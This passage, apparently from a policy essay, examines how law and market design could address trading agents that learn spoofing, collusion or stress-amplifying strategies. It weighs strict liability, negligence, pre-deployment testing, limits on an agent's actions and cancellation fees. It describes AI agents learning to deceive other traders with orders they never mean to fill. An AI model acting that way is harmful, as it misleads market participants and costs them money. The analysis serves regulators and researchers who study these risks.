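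Recent US state laws deal mainly with algorithms that competitors share. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. The law defines a common algorithm as one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. New York passed a law in 2025 on software that coordinates rents among landlords. Such laws could apply to a case like that of the German petrol stations if competing stations had bought the same product. They would do little about two independent Q-learners that each learn to punish a price cut.

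### Whether the missing intent matters

In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argue that self-learning "black box" traders can undermine market abuse laws built on concepts such as intent and causation. The firm may be unable to explain why its agent placed an order, so an investigator cannot trace the order to a human decision. Causation can also be hard to establish if several agents exploit one another's large orders, because it may be impossible to determine which of them misled a particular buyer.

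Judging manipulation by its effects instead of its intent solves only part of the problem. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that EU enforcement probably does not deter manipulation by AI, even though the EU defines manipulation broadly. It argues that wrongdoers do not bear the full cost of their conduct, and that the remainder falls on the rest of the market. Trading in the EU is spread across countries and venues, which makes manipulation hard to detect, and opaque AI systems make it harder to decide who is liable.

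One reply is that intent can arise later. Suppose compliance staff report on 1 March that the agent's large orders almost always disappear after it sells. Nobody intended what it did in February. But if managers read the report and leave the agent running in April, they have chosen to use a program they know places misleading orders. A court could infer the managers' intent from that choice without saying anything about the agent's mind.

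This reply has some merit, but it gives firms a reason not to analyse their agents' orders, since a firm that never does so never acquires the knowledge that would make it liable. Knowledge about one version of an agent also may not apply to the next, because retraining can change what the agent does.

A duty to look for manipulation reduces the first problem. Under Article 16 of the European Union's regulation, trading venues and people who professionally arrange or execute transactions must maintain systems to detect suspicious orders. They must report any reasonable suspicion without delay, including suspicion of attempted manipulation. A firm with this duty cannot easily defend itself by saying that it never checked. Attaching duties to every stage of a system's use could help with the second problem. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl consider this approach for AI trading in general in *The Regulation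 of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*. For a learning agent, the important stages would include each retraining and any move from recorded prices to a market that responds to its orders.

Even with both duties, the reply does not address manipulation that happens before anyone notices it. That may be acceptable for a criminal penalty, since punishing people for what they could not have known seems unfair. It is less satisfactory for compensation, because the traders who lost money in February lost just as much as those who lost money in April.

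### Making firms pay for the harm

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes even if the firm was careful, whereas under *negligence* it pays only if it took too little care. The invented figures for the two market makers illustrate the difference. Honest trading earned 10, while spoofing earned 14 and did harm worth 9.

If the firm always paid for the harm, spoofing would earn it 14 − 9 = 5, so the firm would prefer an honest agent. But if the authorities caught one case in ten and charged only for the harm, the expected payment would be 0.9, and spoofing would still earn 13.1. To make honest trading the better choice, the firm would have to pay at least 40 each time it was caught, more than four times the harm.

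The firm makes these payments, so they affect the agent only if the firm includes their expected cost in the reward or refuses to use an agent that spoofs. A firm that has never thought of spoofing will do neither. Strict liability gives it a reason to consider the possibility, because it will have to pay even for spoofing it did not foresee.

Negligence depends on what a careful firm would have done. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has learned to spoof, and a test that costs 1 would certainly reveal it. The test would prevent expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which is more than it costs, so a firm that skipped it would be careless. If the agent passed the test and later learned to spoof in a way that no reasonable test would have caught, the firm would pay nothing and the victims would bear the loss.

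Negligence works better for faults that engineers already understand. After the Knight Capital disaster, the SEC penalised the firm for inadequate controls without having to show that anyone meant to disturb the market. Loss limits and careful installation of new code were already familiar precautions. The precautions a competent firm should take against a harmful best policy are much less clear, at least until courts or regulators decide that a backtest is not enough.

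Strict liability covers both kinds of harm, but a firm that cannot tell in advance whether its market maker will cause harm may post fewer orders or leave the market. Liability will also work badly against manipulation that takes a fraction of a cent from each of many traders if victims have to prove how much they lost.

### Testing before use

According to Cartea and colleagues, two sets of EU technical rules, RTS 6 and RTS 7, already require firms to test their trading algorithms to ensure that they do not behave in an unintended manner or contribute to disorderly trading. In the US, developers of trading algorithms must register as securities traders, which makes them subject to SEC and FINRA rules.

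The phrase "unintended manner" covers both kinds of harm, since neither designer wanted what their agent did. The difficulty is in testing, because a firm could run a backtest conscientiously and still learn nothing about whether its agent would spoof. To find a harmful best policy, the firm has to let the agent trade against simulated participants who react to its orders, and then check how the agent makes money.

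Harm from failed optimisation is easier to test for than harm from the best policy, because the firm usually wants to find its agent's errors, and comparing the agent with a simple honest strategy may be enough to find them. Longer training may also remove these errors, but it is the wrong response when testing shows that the best policy is itself harmful.

*Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) on the country's proprietary trading firms, identifies market manipulation and poor explainability as risks, and lists the articles of RTS 6 that poor explainability might affect. The two risks are connected because a firm that cannot explain why its agent places large orders will struggle to show that they are legitimate. An explanation in terms of reward would not show whether the orders are legitimate either, since "large buy orders tend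 to precede profitable sales" accurately describes both a spoof and some honest trades.

### Limiting what the agent sees or wants

A regulator could restrict an agent's inputs to keep it from recognising when manipulation would be profitable. In the order-book model, the agent sees its inventory and the tilt of the book. If the tilt were hidden, an agent that had just bought a share with a large order could still infer from its new inventory that the book is probably buy-heavy and that it is a good time to sell. It would time its orders less well but might still spoof. It would also become a worse honest market maker, because it could no longer adjust its quotes to the state of the market.

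Removing large orders from the agent's list of actions would be more effective, and in that model it would rule out the spoof completely. But in real markets, people also place large orders for ordinary reasons. The Futures Industry Association pointed out in comments to the CFTC that traders may enter larger orders than necessary, to be sure of meeting their hedging needs, and then cancel the rest.

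Limiting an agent's objective works only if someone can specify what is forbidden. Byrd's altered reward could suppress only the behaviour that the recogniser detected, and an inventory penalty large enough to guarantee that the agent never spoofs would also stop the firm from making markets.

None of these limits corrects bad learning. An agent with faulty estimates can make bad choices even with a perfect objective. A shorter list of actions may help a little, because the agent has less to learn and fewer ways to do damage.

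### Making manipulation unprofitable

An exchange can make manipulation unprofitable by changing the market, for example by charging a trading fee. The fee automatically reduces an agent's profit, so a good optimiser will respond to it even if nobody at the firm knows about spoofing. This is a large advantage over a fine, which affects the agent's learning only if its designer thinks to include it.

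One proposal is to reduce the *tick size*, the smallest step between permitted prices, so that spreads can narrow. Cartea and colleagues showed that the range of risk aversion at which spoofing is the best policy shrinks with the spread, but the range also moves down. In the two-step example with Apple's spread of 1.17 cents, the large buy order was the best opening for α, the aversion to inventory risk, between about $0.00004 and $0.0002. If the spread halves and the chances of filling an order stay the same, the range becomes about $0.00002 to $0.0001. A market maker with an α of $0.00015 then stops spoofing, but one with an α of $0.00003, which previously bought without spoofing, starts. A smaller tick would probably also change how often orders fill, so an exchange would need to estimate those probabilities again.

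A fee on cancelled and expired orders targets the spoof more directly. In the two-step example, the spoofing plan beats the best alternative by at most about 0.074h, where h is half the spread, or roughly 0.04 cents per share for Apple. Suppose each unit in the model stands for 100 shares and the large order is for 500, of which at most 100 can trade. Spoofing then adds at most about 4.3 cents. The spoofer leaves nearly 400 more shares unfilled, on average, than a trader who uses only small orders, so a fee of about 0.011 cents per unfilled share would make the spoof unprofitable at every level of risk aversion.

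That fee is small, but it would add up for honest traders because they cancel orders constantly. Cartea and colleagues found that when Apple's order book was neutral in April 2023, about 7.0 new buy limit orders arrived per second and traders cancelled about 6.0. An honest market maker that cancelled six shares for every one it traded would pay about 0.07 cents per traded share, roughly an eighth of the half-spread it hopes to earn. It would probably widen its quotes to compensate, which would raise trading costs for ordinary investors.

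The fee would also miss manipulation that doesn't require cancelling orders. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained made money by buying shares and then selling them, and the simulated benchmark manipulator also made completed trades. Removing their incentive would require changing how prices respond to trades or how the benchmark works, much as California's grid operator had to change its payment formula to stop JPMorgan's bids.

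The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Against failed optimisation | Against a harmful best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training | The objective is sound | Often works | Does not help, and may make the harm worse |
| Strict liability | Authorities can detect the harm and its source | Adds to the firm's existing reason to fix losses | Works if expected payments exceed the profit |
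| Negligence | Courts know what a careful firm would do | Works well for familiar faults | Weak until good tests become standard |
| Testing before use | The test resembles the real market | Works, and firms want the result | Works only if simulated traders react |
| Limits on inputs, actions or objectives | Somebody can specify what causes the harm | Helps a little | Works until the agent finds another route |
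| Fees or smaller ticks | The exchange knows which manipulation to expect | Little direct effect | Works against that manipulation, at some cost to honest traders |

Some errors do not fit neatly into the first two rows. Spurious collusion raises the firm's profit, so the firm has no reason to pay for better training, though strict liability could give it one. Changing the market would do little to change the behaviour of an agent whose owner has stopped training it. The agent would keep placing the same orders after they stopped being profitable, so a harmful best policy would become an optimisation failure. But the owner would start losing money, and would then have a reason to check the agent.

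### What supervisors fear

Supervisors have mostly warned about algorithms whose best policy is harmful. Cartea and colleagues report that the OECD in 2021 and the AFM in 2023 expressed concern about algorithms learning to manipulate markets. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that market stress brings more chances to profit, and then act to make it more likely.

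The Bank's scenario is a harder case for the law than spoofing. An agent that sells heavily when prices are already falling may give no false signal, since its orders are real offers to sell. They trade, so there is no intent to cancel. Under Article 12, an authority might have to argue that the agent secured an "abnormal or artificial" price, which requires some view of what the price should have been. If many agents sell at once, each one's contribution may be small.

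Section 9(i) of the US Securities Exchange Act, as published on govinfo, could be relevant because neither of the powers it gives the SEC depends on proving a trader's purpose. The first lets the SEC make rules to prevent manipulation of price levels across the stock market or a substantial part of it. The second lets it restrict trading practices during extraordinary volatility if they have contributed significantly to such volatility before and are reasonably certain to do so again. Because the second power requires evidence from past episodes, it could not stop a newly discovered strategy the first time an agent used it.

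### The case against new rules

The main objection is that nobody has confirmed a case of a deployed program that learned to manipulate by itself. *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), an Oxford thesis, goes further and calls it a misconception that algorithmic trading has meaningfully added to the risk of manipulation. It also rejects the idea that simpler algorithms for executing orders carry less risk than others. Knight's router, which did not learn, supports this second point. If the point is right, regulating only the most sophisticated learners would leave out some programs that are just as risky.

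The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because surveillance is poor at finding this behaviour and outsiders rarely see a program's objective. The thesis also predates most of the experiments with learning traders, but many of those experiments use opponents that never learn, so they probably overstate the risk.

Critics also worry that rules without an intent test would catch honest trading. The Futures Industry Association told the CFTC that unless it had to prove manipulative intent, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited ones. CME, which runs large futures exchanges, argued that traders working in milliseconds cannot assess market conditions before every order. The CFTC declined to require manipulative intent, but for spoofing it kept the requirement that the trader intend to cancel the order.

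When spoofs are rare, even an accurate rule can flag mostly honest trading, which supports the critics. Suppose one trading sequence in 1,000 is a spoof, and a rule based only on the pattern of orders catches 99% of spoofs and wrongly flags 1% of honest sequences. Of every 100,000 sequences, it flags 99 spoofs and 999 honest ones, so about nine in ten flagged sequences are honest. FINRA's requirement of a frequent pattern helps, because an honest trader is less likely to match it repeatedly, but it helps less if the trader's normal business resembles the pattern.

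A rule against any learned behaviour that moves prices could also prohibit trades that make prices more accurate, and firms might respond by using cruder algorithms or trading less. The DRW case illustrates this risk, since the judge found nothing unlawful in bids that the firm knew would raise the settlement price.

These objections are strongest against a new offence with severe penalties and no intent test, and against fees that every market maker has to pay. They are weaker against requiring firms to test agents in a simulator that responds to their orders, since that punishes nobody for honest trading. In the EU, where the ban already covers unintended manipulation, it would be more useful to specify what such a test must include. In US futures markets, even a good test would leave a gap, because a firm that ran it and found nothing would still not have intended to cancel its orders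 if its agent later turned out to be spoofing.
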